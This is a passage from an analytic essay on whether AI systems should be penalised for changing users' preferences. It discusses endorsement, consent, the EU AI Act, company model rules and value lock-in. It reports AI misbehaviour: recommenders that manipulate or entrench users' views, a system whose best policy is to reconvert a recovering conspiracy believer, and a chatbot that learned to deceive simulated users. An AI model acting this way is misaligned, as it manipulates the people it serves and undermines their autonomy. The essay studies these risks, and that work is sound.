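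Requiring approval at both times also rules out changes that most people welcome, since the tired Diana objects to the trainer. Giving the earlier self more information may not win its approval. Pettigrew imagines a self who spends his free time with close friends and at an evening club for disabled adults. He could know everything about parenthood and still prefer the life he has.

### Wanting to want something else

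People also have preferences about their own preferences. A reader who keeps clicking on gossip may wish she enjoyed history. A system that followed this wish could move her tastes toward history without a penalty, but not further toward gossip. The trainer would also escape the penalty if Diana, even when tired, wished she felt like exercising. Pettigrew calls this the higher-order preference approach. It resembles the accounts of autonomy by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who hold that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it in this way.

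The endorsement often changes along with the desire. Pettigrew prefers his current child-free values to the ones he would have as a parent, but he expects that he would prefer the parental values if he became a parent. The designer still has to decide which self's endorsement counts. Counting the later self's would exempt a change that makes someone a contented addict, while counting the earlier self's would penalize the changes that many new parents go through.

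Pettigrew also asks why the higher preference should win when the two conflict, since a person could resolve the conflict by changing either one. Suppose a woman who grew up being told that ambition is unbecoming wishes she didn't want a career. A careers chatbot would pass the test if it talked her out of her ambition but fail if it helped her stop being ashamed of it, although many people would think the second change did her more good.

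Her wish may be an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options a person has. The philosopher Jon Elster popularized the idea with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A system that gains by making its users easier to satisfy has an incentive to produce such preferences. If a music service has little jazz, for example, it benefits when its jazz lovers decide that jazz is overrated. They will approve of their new taste afterwards, but their approval is weak evidence that the change was good for them, because the service gains from making them content with what it offers.

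A ban on all adaptive changes would go too far, however. A runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming because she can still do it, and a health assistant should be free to help her. Carroll and colleagues note that Elster treated changing preferences as a kind of irrationality and that Donald Bruckner disputes this. Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the ones worth acting on are those the person endorses. The swimmer passes this test, but the jazz lover may too if she has used the service long enough to endorse her new taste. Designers would again have to decide when to ask for a user's endorsement.

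### Consent given in advance

Alice, who has health problems, asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If people can authorize influence in advance, the assistant may resist her later wishes without a penalty.

The best argument for this comes from cases of brief temptation. In an example from Pettigrew, it is one o'clock and he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he would rather stay off it than spend thirty. Once he logs on, he will want the thirty minutes, and by half past one he will wish he had stopped after five. If he first installs an app that logs him off after five minutes, he gets the five minutes he wanted, less the cost of the app. The app overrides him only while he disagrees with both his earlier and later selves, so he has little reason to complain.

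The argument is weaker when the new preference lasts. Pettigrew considers the rule that a person should choose the plan that her present preferences rank highest and then follow it exactly. He objects that once a plan covered her whole life, she could never act on a new preference. Suppose Alice's doctor tells her a year later that she is well, and she asks for a pizza. An assistant that still refused would be holding her to her earlier wish after the reason for it was gone.

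Binding a later self removes an option that the later self would have chosen, even when the binding serves the person's life as a whole. Pettigrew presents this as an unsolved problem about whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each self in turn.

Prior consent also gives control to whichever self comes first. If Diana sets up her trainer when she is full of energy, she will agree in advance to be nudged when she is tired. Similarly, if Bob is a believer when he sets up his video feed, he will agree in advance to be shown more videos whenever he begins to doubt. The consent test would then exempt both systems, although it was meant to distinguish between them.

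Designers could reduce these problems by making consent narrow and easy to withdraw after a delay. If Alice could cancel her instruction with a day's notice, the assistant would still refuse when she was hungry at midnight, and she could have her pizza the day after her doctor's good news. A one-day delay works only for temptations that pass within a day, so it wouldn't help Bob, who would still believe the videos a day later.

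### How the change came about

The tests based on approval and consent all rely on some version of the person to judge the change. The alternative is to examine the process that produced it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that people's values are malleable, that changes in them can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. In Ammann's account of this distinction, legitimacy depends largely on how far a person directs the change herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

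This test can distinguish cases that look the same in the model. The adoption campaign fails because it influenced the man without his knowledge. A trainer that Diana can silence just by telling it to stop comes much closer to passing. Neither judgment depends on whether parenthood or exercise is good for people.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that a person can direct a change toward values she doesn't yet have. The difficulty is that if her new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, and if they don't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard's answer is that her present efforts get their point from the values she is trying to acquire. For example, a student who finds opera tedious might keep going to performances because she suspects there is something in it she can't yet hear. Her baseline preferences give opera almost no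 value, so a distance penalty would discourage an assistant from helping her come to value it.

Fabian and Dold describe how such efforts can go well. People try out a version of themselves, notice how it feels, and adjust. In one of their examples, a would-be astronaut keeps skipping the gym but loves her course in astrochemistry. If failing to become an astronaut depresses her, the ambition may suit her and she should find a better way to pursue it. If it doesn't, she may be happier in a research job on the ground. An assistant helping her with this process would have to adjust its advice to her feelings. Derek's assistant didn't adjust its advice to his, and kept pushing him toward poetry when he was miserable.

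Self-direction can't be a strict requirement, though. News of a serious illness can change someone's values at once, and she can neither prepare for the change nor stop it halfway. A strict requirement would penalize a medical chatbot for telling her the truth about her test results, but hardly anyone would want it to withhold them.

A lenient version has the opposite weakness. A reader might pick every article herself, be free to leave the service at any time, and still come to hold views after two years that she would once have found repellent, because the service chose what she could pick from and changed the selection only slightly each day. She chose each article but never saw the overall change. Separately from any penalty, the service could measure that change and report it to her each month. If she learned that politics had grown from one-fifth of her reading to three-fifths, she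 could decide whether to reverse the shift.

### Asking people to review a forecast

A company could also ask people to judge each change before the system is allowed to cause it. A model of the user would forecast how a policy would affect her, and reviewers would approve or reject the predicted change. If the user is the reviewer, this is a practical way to get her approval beforehand. The Open for Debate post notes that many nudges work only on people who don't know about them, so asking first would defeat some kinds of influence. That is an advantage when the influence is a trick, and it wouldn't hinder a tutor, whose explanation works just as well when the student is told about it first.

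Reviewers who see only the forecast don't have to watch any extremist videos behind it, but they also can't see how the change would happen. The honest tutor and the inventor of scandals both have a forecast of 0.7, and reviewers would need to see some of the lessons and some of the scandals to tell them apart. Reviewers would also depend on the forecast's accuracy, and the learned model in the simulation by Carroll's group greatly underestimated the largest change.

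The main objection is that review limits a system to changes whose value the reviewers can recognize. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are harmful. Reviewers reject 45 of the harmful ones, but because they are often unsure, they also reject 190 of the 950 good ones, about four for each harmful change they reject. The rejected changes would probably include most of the unfamiliar ones, such as an interest in music that nobody on the panel knows, or a moral view that few people yet hold. The losses would grow as systems became better at finding such things. A panel of reviewers with similar backgrounds could also impose its own tastes on everyone.

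Someone who favors review can accept these losses. If nobody can judge whether a lasting change in a person's values would be good, that is a reason to hold back, and a company can reconsider a rejected change more easily than it can reverse one that has already happened. This defense is convincing for a system that would affect millions of people's politics or religion, but much less so for a cooking assistant that might suggest an unusual dish.

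### Rules about the means of influence

Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly restricted how systems may influence people, without measuring how much anyone's preferences change. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

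The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Commission first adopted the guidelines two days after the ban took effect, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated July of that year. The final ban is broader than the Commission's original proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, concludes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The word "effect" in the ban would add little if intention were always necessary, although "purposefully" seems to suggest that it is.

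On this reading, the law could reach a chatbot like the one that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to deceive simulated users without being told to. Showing harm would also be difficult, since someone given a false booking confirmation would usually lose a trip and not much more.

The ban may not cover gradual change. A news service can greatly change a reader's preferences over time with true, relevant and openly recommended articles, without using any of the listed techniques. The effects that Gauthier and colleagues found on X would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, unless a court decided that selecting posts was itself manipulative. The ban also requires a distorted decision, and a slow change of taste may never show up in any single decision. A court must still establish a baseline by asking what someone would otherwise have decided, but this is easier for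 one purchase or one vote than estimating how a person's preferences would have developed over several years.

Company rules are worded more broadly, and how they apply is less clear. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI commits to not letting them "be used for targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". This applies most clearly to a customer who uses a model to run a propaganda campaign. It is less clear whether anyone has "used" a model for manipulation when the model learns to flatter users during training and slowly makes them more sure of themselves.

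OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes another safeguard. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, partly because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A model with its own idea of what is good for people would have a reason to change what they want. Even without such an idea, a model can still change people's preferences by accident.

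Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, concentrates on the model's own conduct. It says Claude should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. As a practical check, it adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The government in the adoption example would fail this check on the first day, before the man had formed his later opinion. Slow drift is harder to detect this way, because a model could comfortably disclose everything it did in each of 500 conversations and still miss their combined effect on the person.

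| Rule | What it restricts | Does it apply to unintended influence? | Does it apply to gradual change by honest means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Any measured departure from the baseline | Yes | Yes, including good teaching |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that do significant harm | Yes, on the Future of Privacy Forum's reading | Probably not |
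| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Use of its models for manipulation or to undermine autonomy | Unclear | Only on a broad reading of "autonomy" |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence that exploits weaknesses or bypasses reason | Yes, if the model can recognize it | Probably not |

Rules about means therefore let the honest tutor teach, which a distance penalty discourages, but they miss much of the drift that the penalty was designed to prevent. A company could combine the two approaches by using distance to decide which cases to audit. An auditor who saw a gap of 0.4 would examine what the system had shown the pupil and penalize only the invented scandals. The tutor would then have no reason to teach badly. The auditor would still have no rule for the reader whose views changed over two years of accurate articles that she chose herself.

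## Is the penalty a small-scale form of value lock-in?

A company that penalized its recommender for changing a reader's views would protect her from a drift she never chose as a whole. It would also make her less likely to reach new views, even if they were wiser than her old ones. Across millions of users, this second effect looks a little like what the philosopher William MacAskill calls value lock-in, and a critic could describe the penalty as a mild, local case of it.

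### Value lock-in and reward lock-in

Value lock-in, a central worry of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, occurs when one set of values shapes a society for a very long time and is hard to revise. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot and then sets. The British magazine Prospect summarizes his view as saying that rival moral views are still competing, but some could settle and shape the future indefinitely. This could happen if the world's cultures converged too early, or if someone built an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that put its own values or one group's into effect. The glass comparison relies on a pattern MacAskill sees in history, "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, lists this pattern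 among his contentious claims.

Convergence matters to MacAskill because competition between cultures is one cause of changing values. Passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describe how one culture gains on another through immigration, population growth or coping better with new environments. If the whole world held a single set of values, those values would face much less pressure to change.

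Carroll and colleagues adapted the term to one person. In reward lock-in, an AI system "unnaturally" keeps someone's preferences as they were when it first learned them. If a system learned Bob's preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist. If he happened to recover and asked it to stop, its best policy would be to convert him back, because his new wish would not affect its score. Carroll and colleagues describe reward lock-in as more local and nearer-term than value lock-in, but note that the two could overlap if such systems lasted a long time and spread through society.

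| | Value lock-in | Reward lock-in | Baseline penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose values? | A society's, or the whole world's | One person's | Each user's, under one company's rule |
| For how long? | Indefinitely | The course of a person's dealings with a system | As long as the company keeps the penalty |
| How reversible? | Hardly at all | The system may undo a change of mind | The company can drop the penalty, but users can't recover lost years |
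| By what mechanism? | Cultures converge, or a powerful AI enforces fixed values | The system gains by satisfying the preferences it learned first | The system gains less from content that suits only a changed self |
| Who decides? | Whoever prevails, possibly without planning it | The person's earlier self, and the designers who chose to rely on it | The designers who choose the baseline and the weight |

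The penalty is closer to reward lock-in than to value lock-in in every row except the last, where a few designers set a rule for a great many people.

### The robot that fetches the onions

The critic argues that the penalty makes people keep their baseline values for longer than they otherwise would. A system trained with it gets more reward for outcomes that a user's baseline self would rate highly, and AI systems choose, rank or write a growing share of what people read and discuss. Changes of mind that would have come through those systems therefore become rarer. If people can't easily revise the penalty, the critic concludes, they live under a small-scale form of lock-in.

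The soup-making game based on *Overcooked* shows how a system could prevent a preference change without force. The player's taste for onions starts at 0 and moves toward 1 as she delivers them, and each delivery earns her up to one point, depending on her taste. Suppose she and the robot make ten soups, which takes thirty onions and ten plates. A robot designed to preserve her initial preference could deliver every onion itself and leave her the plates. It would look helpful, and she would never learn that she could have come to love onions.

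The table shows her points under both ways of dividing the work. The pair makes ten soups either way, so their shared points are the same.

| Preferences used for scoring | She carries the 10 plates | She carries the 30 onions |
|---|---|---|
| Her first preferences | 10 | 0 |
| Her preferences at each moment | 10 | 28 |
| Her preferences if she had cooked alone | About 2.5 | About 22.5 |

A robot that maximizes her score by her first preferences gives her the plates, although the onions would earn her nearly three times as many points by the preferences she holds at each moment. A penalty restricts the robot less. If ν times the distance from her first preferences is subtracted from the robot's score, it scores 28 − 28ν when she carries onions and 10 when she carries plates, so it withholds the onions only if ν is above about 0.64. A penalty on departures from initial preferences can therefore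 entrench them, but a small one may not.

The critic next argues that the same penalty has more effect as AI takes up more of a person's life. Suppose a woman would go through ten lasting changes in her values over her life, and the penalty prevents half of those that would come through AI systems. She misses one change if two of the ten would come that way, and four if eight would.

### Changing by other routes

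The last row of the kitchen table shows how much the argument depends on the baseline. If the player had cooked alone, she would have had to carry three onions for every plate. After a few soups, her taste for onions would have varied between about 0.47 and 0.93, averaging 0.75. A robot judged by those preferences leaves her the onions, because she would have come to like them anyway. A natural-shifts baseline therefore lets people change through causes other than the system. It also discourages the system from blocking those changes, which the news service did when it held its reader at 0.2 through an election.

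However, this depends on what would have happened without the system. If the player would never have entered a kitchen without the robot, her baseline taste for onions stays at 0, and the last row becomes the same as the first. A system judged by natural shifts gets no credit for improving on them, and the loss is largest for people with few other sources of new ideas, such as a teenager in a remote village who has a chatbot but knows no well-read people.

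Natural shifts can even produce reward lock-in if the system restarts the baseline at every step. Suppose Bob is a believer today but would recover by the next step if the system left him alone. The natural-shifts objective scores the present step by his current preferences, under which another video is worth 100, so the system shows him one. At the next step he is still a believer and the system does the same calculation, so he never gets the one idle step he needs. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis of systems that make a new plan at each step, this is the best policy under natural-shifts reward. A designer can avoid the problem by starting the baseline at a fixed date before the system began to influence Bob, if there is enough evidence of what he was like then.

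The premise that AI mediates a growing share of what people read is plausible, but that share doesn't measure how much AI influences them. Someone could get all her news through AI systems and still change her values mostly because of an illness, a marriage or a new job. In the experiment on X, for example, the algorithmic feed moved people's political views only slightly. The critic's calculation depends on the share of lasting changes that come through AI, which nobody has measured.

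AI can also replace the ways people used to change. If a student asks a chatbot about religion instead of arguing with her roommate, she misses any change the argument would have caused. A baseline without AI would include that argument, so a system judged against this baseline would have some reason to let her change in the same direction as the argument would have changed her. But designers would have to know how such arguments used to change people, and they will have less evidence as fewer people live without AI.

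### Holding someone back without a motive

A defender of these methods can also reply, following Krueger and colleagues, that removing an incentive to change people doesn't create an incentive to keep them the same. If a reader becomes interested in history on her own, a system trained on the path-specific objective gains nothing by stopping her, as long as its score doesn't depend on her actual tastes.

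The reply is weaker for the penalty on distance, which gives a system an incentive to keep a user near the baseline, as the kitchen calculation shows. Even without that incentive, a system can hold people back because it handles other behavior badly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of *Overcooked* with orders for several kinds of soup. The researchers trained an agent with an existing method, in which it practices with a pool of other artificial players. Every player in the pool settled on making only onion soup. When the trained agent worked with a human partner who wanted to use tomatoes, it spoiled the partner's plan.

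That agent had no baseline and no incentive to oppose tomatoes. A recommender trained to serve a reader's frozen tastes could fail in a similar way. If she took up history, the recommender would have little training in choosing good history for her, and she might lose interest after a week of bad suggestions. Designers who remove an incentive would also have to check how well the system serves people whose tastes have changed.

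### Lifting the penalty

Value lock-in is alarming largely because nobody could reverse it. A company can drop a penalty the next time it trains its system, and a regulator could order it to do so. That reversibility is probably the best reason to deny that the penalty counts as lock-in by MacAskill's definition.

But someone has to want the penalty removed. A user who still has her old tastes has no reason to complain about a system that serves them. Only the person she would have become without the penalty would have one. A music lover who would have discovered opera at twenty won't complain to the company at thirty that she missed it. If the company dropped the penalty then, she could still discover opera, but ten years late.

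Companies might rely on the less drastic remedy of regularly asking users what they want and retraining the system on the answers. Carroll and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a person whose preferences the system has entrenched may just express them again. If the company asks Bob every month whether he wants more conspiracy videos, he says yes each time, and each answer seems to confirm that the system is right about him.

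A company could leave Bob alone for a while before asking. In the example, he recovers after one idle step. Real people may take much longer, since seven weeks without X's algorithm produced no significant change in its users' views. Retraining therefore works best for preferences that fade when the system stops reinforcing them, which are already the easiest to reverse.

### One rule for millions of people

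Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in local because it affects one person. A company that trains one system for a hundred million people makes the same choice for all of them. The effect of that choice on their society depends on whether they share a baseline.

A shared baseline, such as the average of all users' preferences, rewards the company for making its users alike, which is the convergence that worries MacAskill. Personal baselines preserve variety but may slow changes in each user's preferences. A society could then keep many competing views while fewer of its members ever switched between them.

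Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a group, with the changing reward function representing the group's combined preferences. An AI system that advised a government and served the public's combined preferences as they were in its first year would then have an incentive to keep public opinion from changing. At that scale and over decades, reward lock-in would differ from value lock-in mostly in degree.

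MacAskill's advice also counts against a penalty that ignores what the baseline values are. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is unavoidable, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory", though removing the risk altogether would be better. A distance penalty protects a bigot's bigotry as strongly as a curious person's curiosity. The curious person may escape some of the effect if her baseline preferences include a taste for the unfamiliar, because new content would then score well.

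### Feedback loops between people and chatbots

Systems without a penalty may also entrench values, though the critic has so far compared a penalized system with one that leaves people free to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from the users again, so that a population grows more confident in what it already thought. The paper uses "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

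Their mathematical model has N − 1 users and one AI adviser, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. At every step, the users report their overall beliefs to the AI. The AI combines the reports with its own measurements and announces the result, and each user combines the announcement with her own measurements. The AI gives each user's report a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's announcement a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. The users mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, even though it already contains their earlier reports.

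Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs converge on a false value with certainty if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and on the truth if the product is lower. The product measures how much old evidence grows as it passes from the AI to all the users and back. At 1.1, evidence that has gone around fifty times counts for about 117 times its original weight, and the accidents of the first few measurements drown out everything people learn later. At 0.9, it has shrunk to about half a percent, and new measurements correct the old ones.

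With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1, so people don't need to trust the AI very much. Qiu and colleagues add that the condition doesn't automatically hold for huge populations, because people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. They also argue that personalizing a chatbot only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with one for each user. By their formula, a personal chatbot with a single user would meet the condition only if λ₁λ₂ were above 1, which requires much more trust. It might do so, since it would learn from its user far more closely than a general chatbot learns from any one of its users.

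To see whether something similar happens in language, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people and one authority. The simulated people held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the others read the summary and revised their own. On all four topics, initially varied opinions moved close to one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. The result held in eight runs. But the researchers had told the simulated people to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and had given them no new evidence about the topics, whereas real people can check a claim elsewhere or stop listening.

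Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is weaker. It comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

| Test | Result for moral, political and religious ideas |
|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 | Less variety |
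| Trend over time, GPT-3.5-turbo | More variety |
| Trend after each of three model updates | Turned downward every time |
| Heaviest 1 percent of users, after updates | Less variety, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

The updates matter because each new version had learned from more recent human data, so a feedback loop should strengthen when a new version arrives. The downturns fit this, though one of the three disappears under another measure of variety. For the heaviest users, all six versions of the test pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The data also record what people wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what they value. A user who asks about fewer moral questions may not have changed her mind on any of them.

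None of these systems had a baseline penalty, so the findings don't show that a penalty causes lock-in. If the loop is real, the findings are a reason to want a penalty. In the mathematical model, the loop arises because the AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced. If it learned only from what each user would have believed on her own evidence, old evidence would stop circulating, and everyone's beliefs would converge on the truth no matter how much they trusted the AI. The penalty uses the same kind of counterfactual as its baseline.

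The benefit would disappear if the company estimated the baseline from people the system had already influenced. The system's past effects would then count as the users' natural views, and the penalty would discourage people from moving away from them. Together, the feedback loop and the penalty would come closer to value lock-in than either would alone, especially if the same few models served most of the world.

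### What realists and anti-realists can say

The users in the mathematical model can converge on a falsehood because the quantity they are estimating has a true value. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are likewise true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny it. This dispute affects what counts as a loss when a penalty slows changes in people's values, but not how much the penalty slows them.

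Suppose a woman asks an assistant where eggs come from. It answers honestly, and over the following months she comes to care about the suffering of hens, which she would never have thought about without the assistant. A penalty would give the assistant a reason to answer in a way that left her preferences unchanged.

A realist who believes that the suffering of hens matters will count this as a cost of the penalty. It is a cost even if she never misses her concern for hens and nobody complains. Across a population, such losses could be the most serious objection to the penalty, because people who have missed a moral improvement often can't tell that they have. MacAskill's recommendation to make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in supports the same objection.

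But realists needn't reject the penalty, because the existence of moral truths doesn't make a recommender likely to lead people toward them. Suppose that AI systems would cause 100 lasting moral changes, 30 improvements and 70 corruptions. A penalty that prevented half of each kind would prevent 15 improvements and 35 corruptions. If 60 of the changes were improvements instead, it would prevent 30 improvements and 20 corruptions. A system trained for clicks has no evident tendency to lead people toward moral truth, so a realist could reasonably guess that the first case better describes such systems and the second a careful tutor. To do better than guess, someone would have to judge the moral views themselves, which designers hoped to avoid by using a baseline.

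A realist could also support the penalty for a limited time. MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what is valuable. The penalty might protect such a debate by keeping commercial systems from settling moral questions first, but only if people could still change their minds by talking to one another and somebody later lifted the penalty.

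For an anti-realist, no standard independent of what people care about makes the woman's new concern better than her old indifference, so the realist's complaint about lost moral truth has no force. But no such standard favors her old indifference either, and that indifference may have come from her upbringing and from cheerful pictures on egg cartons. An anti-realist can therefore reject the penalty because it favors whatever values she happened to have under the baseline without giving a reason to prefer them.

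An anti-realist can accept the penalty on the basis of what people want. Many people would object to a company changing their values for profit, and this objection can justify a rule without assuming that their present values are correct. It supports penalizing steering for profit much better than penalizing honest answers about hens, because few people want an assistant to keep facts from them to preserve their opinions.

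Anti-realists can also ask what a person would want under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (2004) would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If the woman would care about hens once she was well informed, an anti-realist who uses this standard can also count the loss of that concern as bad. Carroll and colleagues' doubts about ever reaching a perfect state of mind apply here too.

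Realists and anti-realists differ most if the penalty works so well that nobody misses what it prevented. Imagine a society that stays near its baseline for a century, never thinks about hens, is content, and wouldn't care about hens even if fully informed. A realist can still say that its members are making a serious mistake. An anti-realist who cares about hens can object to how they live and try to persuade them, but she can't say that they have overlooked a moral fact.
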